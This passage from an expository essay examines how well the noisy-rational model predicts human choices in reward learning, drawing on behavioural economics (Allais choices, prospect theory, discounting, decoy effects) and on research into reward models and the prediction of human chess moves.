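Simplicity can't rule out the reversed goals either, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. These results hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The paper also conjectures, with supporting examples, that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, since it has to record details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

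So a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about goals or rationality that it can't get from observation. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the noisy-rational model to other assumptions that would also be sufficient. A designer could assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, or could study their errors in tasks where the reward is already known. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. They think it might avoid the problem, because it explains mistakes as the result of saving effort and makes it unlikely that someone would work hard to defeat their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that anyone could carry out such an analysis in practice. They also thought noisy rationality was too strong an assumption, since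 it leaves out bias, and hoped to find one that was weaker but still stronger than simplicity alone.

### Does a reward model need more than the right order?

Sun and colleagues argue that developers can relax about the formula, because a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people choose each answer. It only has to rank the answers correctly. They call this order consistency. For any two answers with different true rewards, the learned rewards must differ in the same direction:

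(learned reward of a − learned reward of b) × (true reward of a − true reward of b) > 0

If the true rewards of three answers are 1, 2 and 3, learned rewards of 1, 10 and 11 pass the test. A system that writes many answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one will pick the same answer with either set of rewards.

To learn the order of answers from imperfect annotators, Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better of two answers with a probability that is 50% when their rewards are equal and rises with the gap between them. The exact shape of the rise doesn't matter, so the assumption covers both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's. They prove that a reward model that reproduces the annotators' choices almost perfectly also gets the true order mostly right, although the guarantee is strong only if annotators rarely pick the worse answer.

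This supports fitting Bradley–Terry even when it isn't exactly true, but it also means developers could fit something else. Sun and colleagues tried a plain classifier, which looks at each answer separately and estimates whether it won its comparison. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. They then used each learned reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and checked the pick against the annotating model's scores. The classifier generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators made errors exactly as Bradley–Terry describes, so even a correct model of the annotators didn't guarantee the best reward model.

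One weakness of the argument from order is that it assumes errors depend only on the size of the reward gap and that annotators are right more often than wrong at every gap. Someone who regularly prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one violates these assumptions, and a model that learned their choices perfectly would learn the wrong order.

The other problem is that many systems use the size of the reward as well as the order. The formula for the best policy in RLHF contains exp(r / τ). If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and τ is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Size also matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. With the earlier values of 4 for coffee, 2 for tea and 0 for an empty cup, coffee was the better choice despite a one in four chance of an empty cup. If a robot learns 2.2,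 2 and 0 instead, it has the order right, but it calculates an expected utility of only 1.65 for coffee and so brings tea.

### How people interpret one another

Psychologists have found that people seem to use something like the noisy-rational model when they interpret others. In the best-known study, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants an animated figure moving around a simple map with obstacles and several possible goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. They compared these judgements with the output of a program that assumed the figure planned its route noisily but rationally, and used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its movements. The program's answers closely matched the participants'. In 2017, Alan Jern and colleagues reported similar results for one-off choices. Their participants judged how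 strongly different decisions showed that somebody liked a particular item, and a program that used the noisy-rational model to infer preferences from choices accounted well for their judgements.

These experiments measured onlookers' judgements, so they don't show that people behave noisily but rationally. The figure on the map was a drawing that followed a path set by the researchers, and it had no goals. If everyone saw others as more rational than they are, the program would match the onlookers just as well. Onlookers can misjudge behaviour, for example by crediting the commuter who always takes the longer route with a reason they don't have.

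The findings support using the model differently, to predict what an onlooker will conclude from a movement. This is valuable for a robot whose partner has to guess what it is about to do. The findings also fit Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions. A designer might reasonably want a machine to share those assumptions, so that it reaches conclusions about people that other people would accept.

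People interpret behaviour differently, though, so there is no single human standard to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. The noisy-rational model may describe what human interpretations have in common, but the details depend on who is interpreting.

### What people might endorse on reflection

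Another defence accepts that people depart from expected utility and treats the departures as mistakes that they would want to correct. A machine that helps them should then work out what they would choose without the mistakes. This defence rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from the two usual conditions for representing preferences by a single number, which decision theorists call completeness (the person can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them) and transitivity (the rankings are consistent). It adds two conditions about probabilities:

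- Continuity: preferences change smoothly as probabilities change.
- Independence: a preference for A over B stays the same if both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as though they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show why a person should want consistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee. They have water and will pay a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for water. They end up with the water they started with and three fewer pennies, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Most people who noticed this would agree that something had gone wrong.

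Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object mainly to completeness. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Someone may find neither option better and yet not be indifferent, because adding a small sum of money to one option wouldn't decide the choice. A utility function can't express this because it must give one option a higher number or give both the same number, and if the numbers were the same, the small sum would decide the choice.

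Defenders also apply the money pump argument to this case. Suppose the person can stay in the democracy with a grant of £1,000. A trader offers the secure country instead, and they accept because it is no worse. The trader then offers the democracy without the grant. They may accept that too, because it is no worse than the secure country, which would leave them £1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, reply that the person can avoid this loss by always refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. They turned down the democracy with the grant, so they would refuse the democracy without it.

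The rule makes a person's choices depend on what they turned down earlier, but some decision theorists think a rational person should consider only the options still open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the example counts against that principle. The dispute isn't settled, but it means a designer can't simply assume that rationality requires completeness.

They also object that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for many utility functions, so a sensible person with limited time might not attempt it. And because almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, they argue that the theory gives little guidance on which goals are worth having. They accept that people can usually trade off their values within a limited task, so the difficulty of making such trade-offs matters more for a general-purpose assistant that advises on emigration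 than for a robot that fetches drinks.

How far people endorse the conditions is partly an empirical question. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a choice problem that tests independence. Participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Even if this defence succeeded completely, it would not be enough to support the noisy-rational model. The conditions describe consistent choice but not how real choices depart from it. To find out what a person would endorse on reflection, a learner has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes, which requires an accurate account of those mistakes, including the systematic ones.

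### Simulated people

Researchers also use the model partly out of habit. They often test their algorithms on simulated people, who often follow the noisy-rational formula. Simulation avoids the expense of human labels. Sun and colleagues used up to 40,000 labels in each experiment, and no laboratory could pay people to label thousands of different set-ups. Simulation also gives researchers a known reward function to check the answers against, which they never have for a real person.

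Testing these algorithms on simulated people can be circular. An algorithm that assumes a certain pattern of errors will tend to do well on simulated people who make errors in that pattern, as the robot did in the simulations by Bobu and colleagues. A good score shows that the algorithm works if people behave as the model describes, but it doesn't show whether they do.

The simulation can also hide difficulties that a person would notice. Sun and colleagues found that reward models improved when annotators compared answers to different prompts instead of two answers to the same prompt. Their artificial annotators made errors that depended only on the reward gap, so a change of subject did not in itself make them less accurate. A person asked whether a good apology to a professor is better than a good recipe for soup may find the question much harder, or may not think it makes sense.

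Some researchers have tried to make the simulations more realistic. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, uses simulated teachers that make mistakes, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what they saw most recently. Lindner and El-Assady welcome it as a step forward, but note that its teachers are based on neither human data nor the psychological research on bias.

Lindner and El-Assady call for models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. A personal model would allow for differences in character and expertise. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can't but may still be able to judge someone else's attempt. A contextual model would allow for the setting, since a doctor probably checks an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. A dynamic model would allow for people learning, tiring or losing interest during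 the interaction. Lindner and El-Assady admit that such models would make learning harder for the algorithm, and that neither neuroscience nor psychology yet describes people at a level of detail that an algorithm could use.

Later work has adopted parts of this programme but kept the formula. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the person starts with a poor idea of what they will enjoy. At each moment they choose by the noisy-rational formula, using their current estimates of the rewards, and the average error in those estimates shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. We therefore no longer have to assume that a person who keeps trying a bad café in the first week likes it. But once the estimates are accurate, the model again treats every remaining mistake as random.

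## How do people's choices depart from expected utility?

Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have found simple choices in which most people depart from expected utility in the same direction. Some of these choices contradict the noisy-rational formula, whatever the person values and whatever β is.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two hypothetical choices. The first is between:

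- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second is between:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees that they win something. In the second choice they will probably win nothing whichever option they pick, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose D for its bigger prize.

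Let u(x) be the utility of x million francs. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100) + 0.01 · u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0)

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 · u(500) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100) + 0.89 · u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(0) gives

0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100)

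This is the reverse of the earlier result. The argument assumes nothing about u, so no degree of caution about money can explain the pattern. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence condition, this shared chance should not affect which option people prefer.

Adding noise to the model doesn't explain these choices much better. The gap in expected utility between A and B is the same as the gap between C and D, so the noisy-rational formula predicts that the same share of people take the safer option both times. If that share is p, a fraction p(1 − p) choose A and D, and the same fraction choose B and C. Random error can make up to half of all answers inconsistent, but the inconsistent answers should split evenly between the two patterns. This also holds if people differ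 in their values and in β.

The split is often very uneven. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version in 1979 with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. Of their 75 participants, 59% gave the answers corresponding to A and D, and nobody gave the opposite pair. John Conlisk put a dollar version of the original question to 236 people in 1989, and 44% chose A and D while 7% chose B and C.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, or when the middle prize is close to the top one. It nearly disappears in some experiments with small stakes. In one laboratory study they cite, only 4 of 79 participants made either pair of choices that violates expected utility when the sums were small and hypothetical,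 and 6 of 74 did when the sums were small and real.

The pattern can also reverse. B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the points evenly between those two outcomes instead, more people tend to choose B and C than A and D. This is still a problem for the noisy-rational formula, which predicts equal numbers of each. The formula does better on the small-stakes results, where it fits more than nine people in ten.

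### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to describe choices like these, and revised it in 1992. The theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and gives each an uneven value:

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and −λ · (−x)^a for a loss

Their 1992 estimates were a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so a loss counts a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight:

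w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

They estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, this turns a probability of 1% into a weight of 5.5%, 10% into 19%, 90% into 71% and 99% into 91%.

A gamble that pays a single prize x with probability p is worth w(p) · v(x). With these numbers, a 10% chance of winning $25 is worth as much as a certain $3.70, although it pays $2.50 on average. A 90% chance is worth about $17, although it pays $22.50 on average. The attitudes switch for losses, so the person would pay $3.34 to get rid of a 10% chance of losing $25, but only $18.71 to get rid of a 90% chance. People seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses, which psychologists call the fourfold pattern.

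If there are several prizes, the 1992 version weights the chance of getting at least a given amount. The best prize gets w(its probability). The next gets w(the sum of the two probabilities) minus the best prize's weight. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais choices, B offers a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Its value is 0.92 times that of a sure 2,400, so the person takes the sure amount. In the second choice, the value of a 33% chance of 2,500 is 1.02 times that of a 34% chance of 2,400, so the person switches to the riskier option, as most people did.

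The same 1992 estimates fail to predict the common pattern with Allais's own prizes. Under these estimates, 500 million is worth 4.1 times as much as 100 million, which makes B worth about 1.5 times as much as A. Prospect theory can fit the pattern with a value function that flattens more at high stakes, but a designer can't assume the 1992 estimates hold for every choice.

Later measurements support this caution. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers. The exponent for gains averaged 0.67 rather than 0.88, and sensitivity to changes in probability averaged 0.68, where 1 means taking probabilities at face value. Nearly every future study should find a sensitivity below 1, but its exact size is hard to predict because the known differences between studies explained only about a fifth of its variation.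 The way experimenters asked the question was the most important predictor overall.

The reference point also matters in another pair of the 1979 problems. Suppose someone has just received 1,000 and can either take another 500 for certain or toss a coin for another 1,000. In the second problem, they have received 2,000 and must either give up 500 or toss a coin to see whether they lose 1,000. Both problems offer the same final amounts, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and the coin toss in the second. A reward function that depends only on the person's final wealth can't explain the switch. Some developers now train language models with objectives that use the prospect-theory value function.

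Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The sums of money were hypothetical and scaled to local incomes. The results replicated for 94% of the problems and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used as evidence. However, when the effects were counted separately for each country, 77% were smaller than the originals.

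The comparison that failed to replicate had also shown the weakest effect in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky had asked people to choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, with the sums presented as either gains or losses. The odds of choosing the 20% chance were 2.56 times as high for gains as for losses. In the replication, the ratio was about 1.03.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of choices and expected utility for about 44%. Prospect theory has an advantage in this comparison because, in a pair of problems like Allais's, it allows three of the four possible pairs of answers, while expected utility allows two. Random answers would therefore fit prospect theory 75% of the time and expected utility 50% of the time. This makes the 91% less impressive, but expected utility's 44% is still lower than random answers would produce.

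### Choices between dates

People also make systematic departures when they choose between rewards at different times. Someone may prefer fifteen units of money in 12 days to ten in 10 days, but prefer ten now to fifteen in two days. The usual description is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r after a delay of d days has the value

value = r / (1 + kd)

With k = 1, fifteen on day 12 is worth 15/13, or 1.15, and ten on day 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, so the person waits for the fifteen. When the choice is between ten now and fifteen in two days, the ten is worth 10 and the fifteen is worth 15/3, or 5, so the person takes the ten.

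Suppose a person discounts rewards by a constant daily factor γ. They prefer a reward of 15 in 12 days to a reward of 10 in 10 days only if 15γ^12 > 10γ^10, which means γ² > 2/3. They prefer 10 now to 15 in two days only if 10 > 15γ², which means γ² < 2/3. No constant discount factor meets both conditions.

Random error doesn't produce the reversal either. If γ is 0.9, the discounted value of the later reward is higher than that of the earlier one by 2.15 in the near choice and by 0.75 in the distant one. With β = 1, the noisy-rational formula predicts that 90% of people wait in the near choice and 68% in the distant one. Adding the same delay to both options moves the predicted share who wait towards 50% but never below it.

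The pattern may still be sensible if a promised reward might fall through and the person doesn't know how high the daily risk is. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that averaging over the possible risks can give exactly the hyperbolic formula. A reward that has survived ten days is probably safe, so two more days add little risk. This explains the two choices above if the person makes both today, but not why someone would plan to wait for the fifteen and then take the ten when day 10 arrives, because by then they have good evidence that the reward is safe.

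### Adding a third option

The example of the red and blue buses showed that similar options take customers from each other. Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. In the attraction effect, the new option is clearly worse than one of the existing options but not clearly worse than the other. In a study published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between six dollars and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, 2% chose it, and the share who took the good pen rose to 46%.

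In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle of a range. Simonson and Tversky found that people split evenly between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. When a third, much more expensive camera was also available, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera went from being chosen as often as the cheapest to being chosen about 2.6 times as often.

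Luce's axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. The attraction effect also breaks a weaker rule, that adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In the noisy-rational formula, a new option adds a positive term to the denominator, so the probability of choosing each existing option falls. Correlated noise, which solved the bus problem, doesn't help here. Whenever the pen has the highest utility of the three options, it also has a higher utility than the cash, so it can't be chosen more often from the larger set unless the extra pen changes what the other options are worth to the person.

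The range of options might affect a person's choice for a good reason. A shopper who knows little about cameras can treat the range in the shop as evidence of how advanced a camera an ordinary buyer needs.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Allais's questions are famous partly because people's answers to them often violate expected utility, so they don't show how well the theory predicts choices between ordinary gambles. Measuring this requires a large and varied set of choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin et al., 2019) introduced the first version of such a dataset, now known as choices13k, with more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems.

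Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of these problems. Each participant chose between pairs of gambles and received real money for one choice, which the computer selected at random. The researchers trained neural networks to find the best version of each theory, rather than testing particular versions. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility function, and the choice probabilities followed the noisy-rational formula, with a fitted noise parameter that plays the role of β. For prospect theory, it could also learn any weighting of the probabilities. A third network took both gambles as input and could use their information in any way.

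| Model | What it can use | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility function and any probability weighting | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, combined according to both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Everything about both gambles | 84.8% |

The researchers tested every model on problems that were not in its training data. Expected utility with noise did quite well, and prospect theory improved on it by less than a percentage point. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory.

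An unrestricted network doesn't explain much, so Peterson and colleagues looked for a simpler model that predicted equally well. Their mixture of theories has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two probability weightings, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each function to use. The largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs varied were the best predictors of how much the model used each utility function. The results suggest that loss aversion and probability weighting are real but don't affect every choice.

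The mixture has a separate rule for cases where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. It predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble, however much worse it is. This conflicts with the noisy-rational formula and looks more like occasional inattention.

The ranking depends on how much data the models have. Theories written by people tended to beat the networks with the amounts of data typical of earlier experiments, but the networks overtook them as the data grew. In some settings, this may happen with little data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a prediction competition in which fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychological theories after training on 210 pairs of gambles. Researchers have since also tested language models on choices13k.

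Most of these results concern the share of a group that chose each gamble. A share of 70% could come from people who each choose one gamble 70% of the time, or from 70% who always choose it and 30% who never do. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants. Its mean squared error on their unseen choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

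### Are the departures mistakes?

A person's choices alone don't show whether they give a 1% risk so much weight because they mind it that much or because they have misjudged it. An assistant that buys insurance for them needs to know which, because it should respect the weight in the first case, but in the second they might prefer the assistant to correct for it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that expected utility is often the wrong standard. In his view, people use simple rules, or heuristics, that suit the environments they live in. With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, he proposed one for gambles in 2006, called the priority heuristic. For gains, the person goes through three steps:

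1. Compare the smallest payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise compare the chances of getting the smallest payoff. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the largest payoff.

This reproduces the Allais pattern without using utilities. A's smallest payoff is 100 million and B's is nothing, so the person stops at the first step and takes A. The smallest payoff is nothing for both C and D, with chances of 89% and 90%, so the person reaches the last step and takes D.

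Simple rules can also be accurate. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared several ways of judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities is larger. One rule uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes the two. Across 20 sets of data, it was right about new cases 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, which uses all the clues. Regression had fitted the old cases better, but partly by fitting chance patterns that did not hold in the new ones.

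This is good evidence that ignoring information can help when people have to estimate something from limited data, but weaker evidence about gambles whose probabilities are stated. Someone who followed the priority heuristic literally would take a certain $11 over a 99% chance of $100. The heuristic is meant only for gambles with similar average payouts, so people need another way to notice when the averages are far apart.

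Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a formal version of resource rationality in 2020. Of all the procedures that a mind could run, the person should use the one with the highest

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of running the procedure

In earlier work with Ming Hsu, they applied this to rare events. Someone who judges a gamble by imagining a handful of outcomes will usually miss a 1% chance of disaster. It can therefore help to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, although this gives them too much influence on the final judgement. On this account, people overweight rare disasters as a side effect of using a good shortcut. But the researcher has to decide how much to penalise mental effort and which procedures are available, and with enough freedom in those decisions, almost any habit could look optimal.

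Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the familiar patterns also appear when there is no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one random box. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

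Participants made that mistake in the direction that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Oprea found that the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one kind of task tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

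Critics replied that the experiment had confused people. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, re-analysed the data and found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. According to a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 21% of participants valued some prospect above a strictly better one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

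The post also explains how careless answers could look like the probability weighting in prospect theory. Participants gave their valuations by picking a row from a list of amounts. Someone who picks rows at random from a list running from $0 to $25 will give an average valuation of about $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose errors fell sharply as they worked through them. Among those who made no errors on these questions, the typical participant valued the mirrors correctly, but the average valuation still departed from the right answer in the direction of prospect theory, as did about three quarters of the individual wrong valuations. In a shorter reply to the blog, Oprea denies having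 rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

The lopsided errors don't settle the dispute, because careless answers on a list would be lopsided in the same direction. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to settling it, using experiments with more than 4,000 participants. The experiments mainly tested people's avoidance of small risks and the common-ratio effect, in which people become more willing to take the riskier of two gambles when the experimenter cuts both chances of winning by the same proportion. Both patterns were strong in real lotteries. In riskless versions, they were much weaker when the researchers emphasised that there was no risk, or counted only the tasks that participants had understood.

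For those two patterns, confusion explains most of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices. People may still choose badly when the risk is real. Bernheim and colleagues found that checking for misunderstandings missed a substantial share of the objectively bad choices in the riskless tasks, and they suspect it misses many in risky ones too. They also criticise a common alternative, treating low confidence as a sign of error, because people often said they were unsure of a choice only because they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off.

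### What a fitted β can absorb

In a choice between two options, changing β moves the predicted shares towards or away from 50%, but doesn't change which option is predicted to be chosen more often. A fitted β can therefore account for differences in how carefully people choose. It can also account for some errors that look systematic, such as valuations that drift towards the middle of a price list. If the model treats each row of the list as an option, a low β spreads the answers across the rows. Answers near the bottom of the list then have more room to err upwards than downwards, which moves their average towards the middle.

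Noise could explain part of the common-ratio effect. Suppose 80% of people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so the noisy-rational formula predicts that 59% will prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, only 35% did. In the replication by Ruggeri and colleagues, about 49% did, so noise could account for much more of the change. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) shows, with nearly 15,000 observations from 39 articles, that the size of the effect also varies with the experimental design.

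Changing β can't make the formula fit a reversal in the majority preference, as in the Allais choices and choices between dates. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B and 30% choose C over D. The formula must give the same share in both cases, so its best fit is 55%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points each time. Fitting the model would make these people look careless or nearly indifferent, even if each of them would answer the same way tomorrow. The formula also can't reproduce the attraction and compromise effects. If two cameras sell equally well when only those two are offered, the formula gives them equal value and therefore equal shares in any larger set, whatever β is.

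Departures like these reduce the accuracy of expected-utility models less in a broad sample of gambles than in problems chosen to reveal them. Peterson and colleagues trained an expected-utility model with a fitted noise parameter and a free choice of utility function. The unrestricted network correctly predicted the majority's choice in only 3.4 more problems per hundred than this model did.

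## How well does it predict people who plan ahead or play against others?

Someone choosing between two gambles with stated odds has all the relevant facts. In a longer task, the value of the next action depends on everything that could follow it, which may be more than anyone can work out. A chess player has about thirty possible moves on each turn, and so does the opponent, so looking three moves ahead for both sides means comparing about 30^6 sequences, or 729 million. The noisy-rational formula doesn't account for this difficulty, because it starts from the action values of the best policy and then adds noise, as though the person had done the whole calculation correctly and made a mistake only in the final choice.

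Suppose a chess move wins a pawn but lets the opponent trap the queen three moves later. Players usually count a queen as worth nine pawns, so the move is eight pawns worse than one that changes nothing. At β = 1, with value measured in pawns, the formula gives a 0.03% probability of choosing it over the neutral move. A player who looks only two moves ahead sees only the extra pawn, and applying the formula to what they see raises the probability to 73%. The same player would rarely leave the queen where the opponent could take it immediately. Both mistakes lose about the same amount of material, so no value of β can make one common and the other rare.

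### Predicting chess moves

Chess is convenient for measuring this because programs can find moves close to the best one, and websites keep records of hundreds of millions of games between players with known ratings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the site Lichess, where the average rating is about 1500 and one player in ten is above 2000. They took 10,000 games from each 100-point range between 1100 and 1900 and counted how often a program picked the move the person had played. They left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

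"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" compares three kinds of chess program. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, searches through possible continuations, and the researchers weakened it by limiting the depth of the search, as chess sites do to give ordinary players a chance. Leela learns by playing against itself, and they weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training. They built the third kind, Maia, by training nine neural networks to predict human moves, each on 12 million games by players in one rating range.

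| Program | Player rating it predicted best | Moves predicted correctly at that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weak version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strong version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

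Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it play worse, but not more like a weaker person. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were among the best at predicting weak players. This supports assuming optimality, since the best available move was a better guess than the move from a shallow search. But Maia predicted players better than either engine at every rating it was trained on, and each Maia network was most accurate for players near its training range.

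The likely reason is that a depth limit cuts off every line of play at about the same point, so the engine finds nearly everything up to that point and nothing beyond it. A person follows a few lines, sometimes a long way, and can overlook a bishop in the corner that could take a piece on the next move. Adding a search through possible continuations to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

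Newer programs have passed the 2020 figures. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares three generations of Maia on the same set of about 884,000 positions from fast games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the new Maia-3 predicted 57.1%. The improvement held across a wide range of ratings and was larger for stronger players. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.2% on slower games, with a peak of 57.4% for players rated 1900 to 1999. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, November 2026) reports 57.9% for a program that takes the players' clocks into account, against 57.5% for Maia-3 on the same positions. No program could predict every move, because players with the same rating often make different moves in the same position, but nobody knows how much higher the figures could go.

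Two of the improvements bear directly on the noisy-rational model. One came from giving the programs the previous moves of the game. The last twelve half-moves (a half-move is one player's move) raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the last twenty raised Otter's by 5. The formula assumes that errors are independent once the position is known. If that were true, earlier moves would add almost nothing to the prediction, because the best chess move depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as those about castling and repeated positions. Earlier moves help because people stick to plans, including bad ones. Some of the gain may also come from what those moves reveal about a player's style, or about skill that the rating doesn't capture.

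The other improvement came from giving the program the time left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu measured how far each human move fell short of Stockfish's choice. The average shortfall was 0.60 of a pawn when players had more than half their time left and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5%. Without the clock, the program played more weakly than people did when they had plenty of time and more strongly when they had little. A noisy-rational model with one β for the whole game would have the same fault.

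The researchers also checked that the clock itself was responsible, rather than the kind of position that tends to arise late in a game. In positions where players were nearly out of time, people made serious mistakes on 11.6% of moves and the program on 11.4%. When the researchers reran the same positions with the clock inputs showing plenty of time, the program's rate fell to 9.0%.

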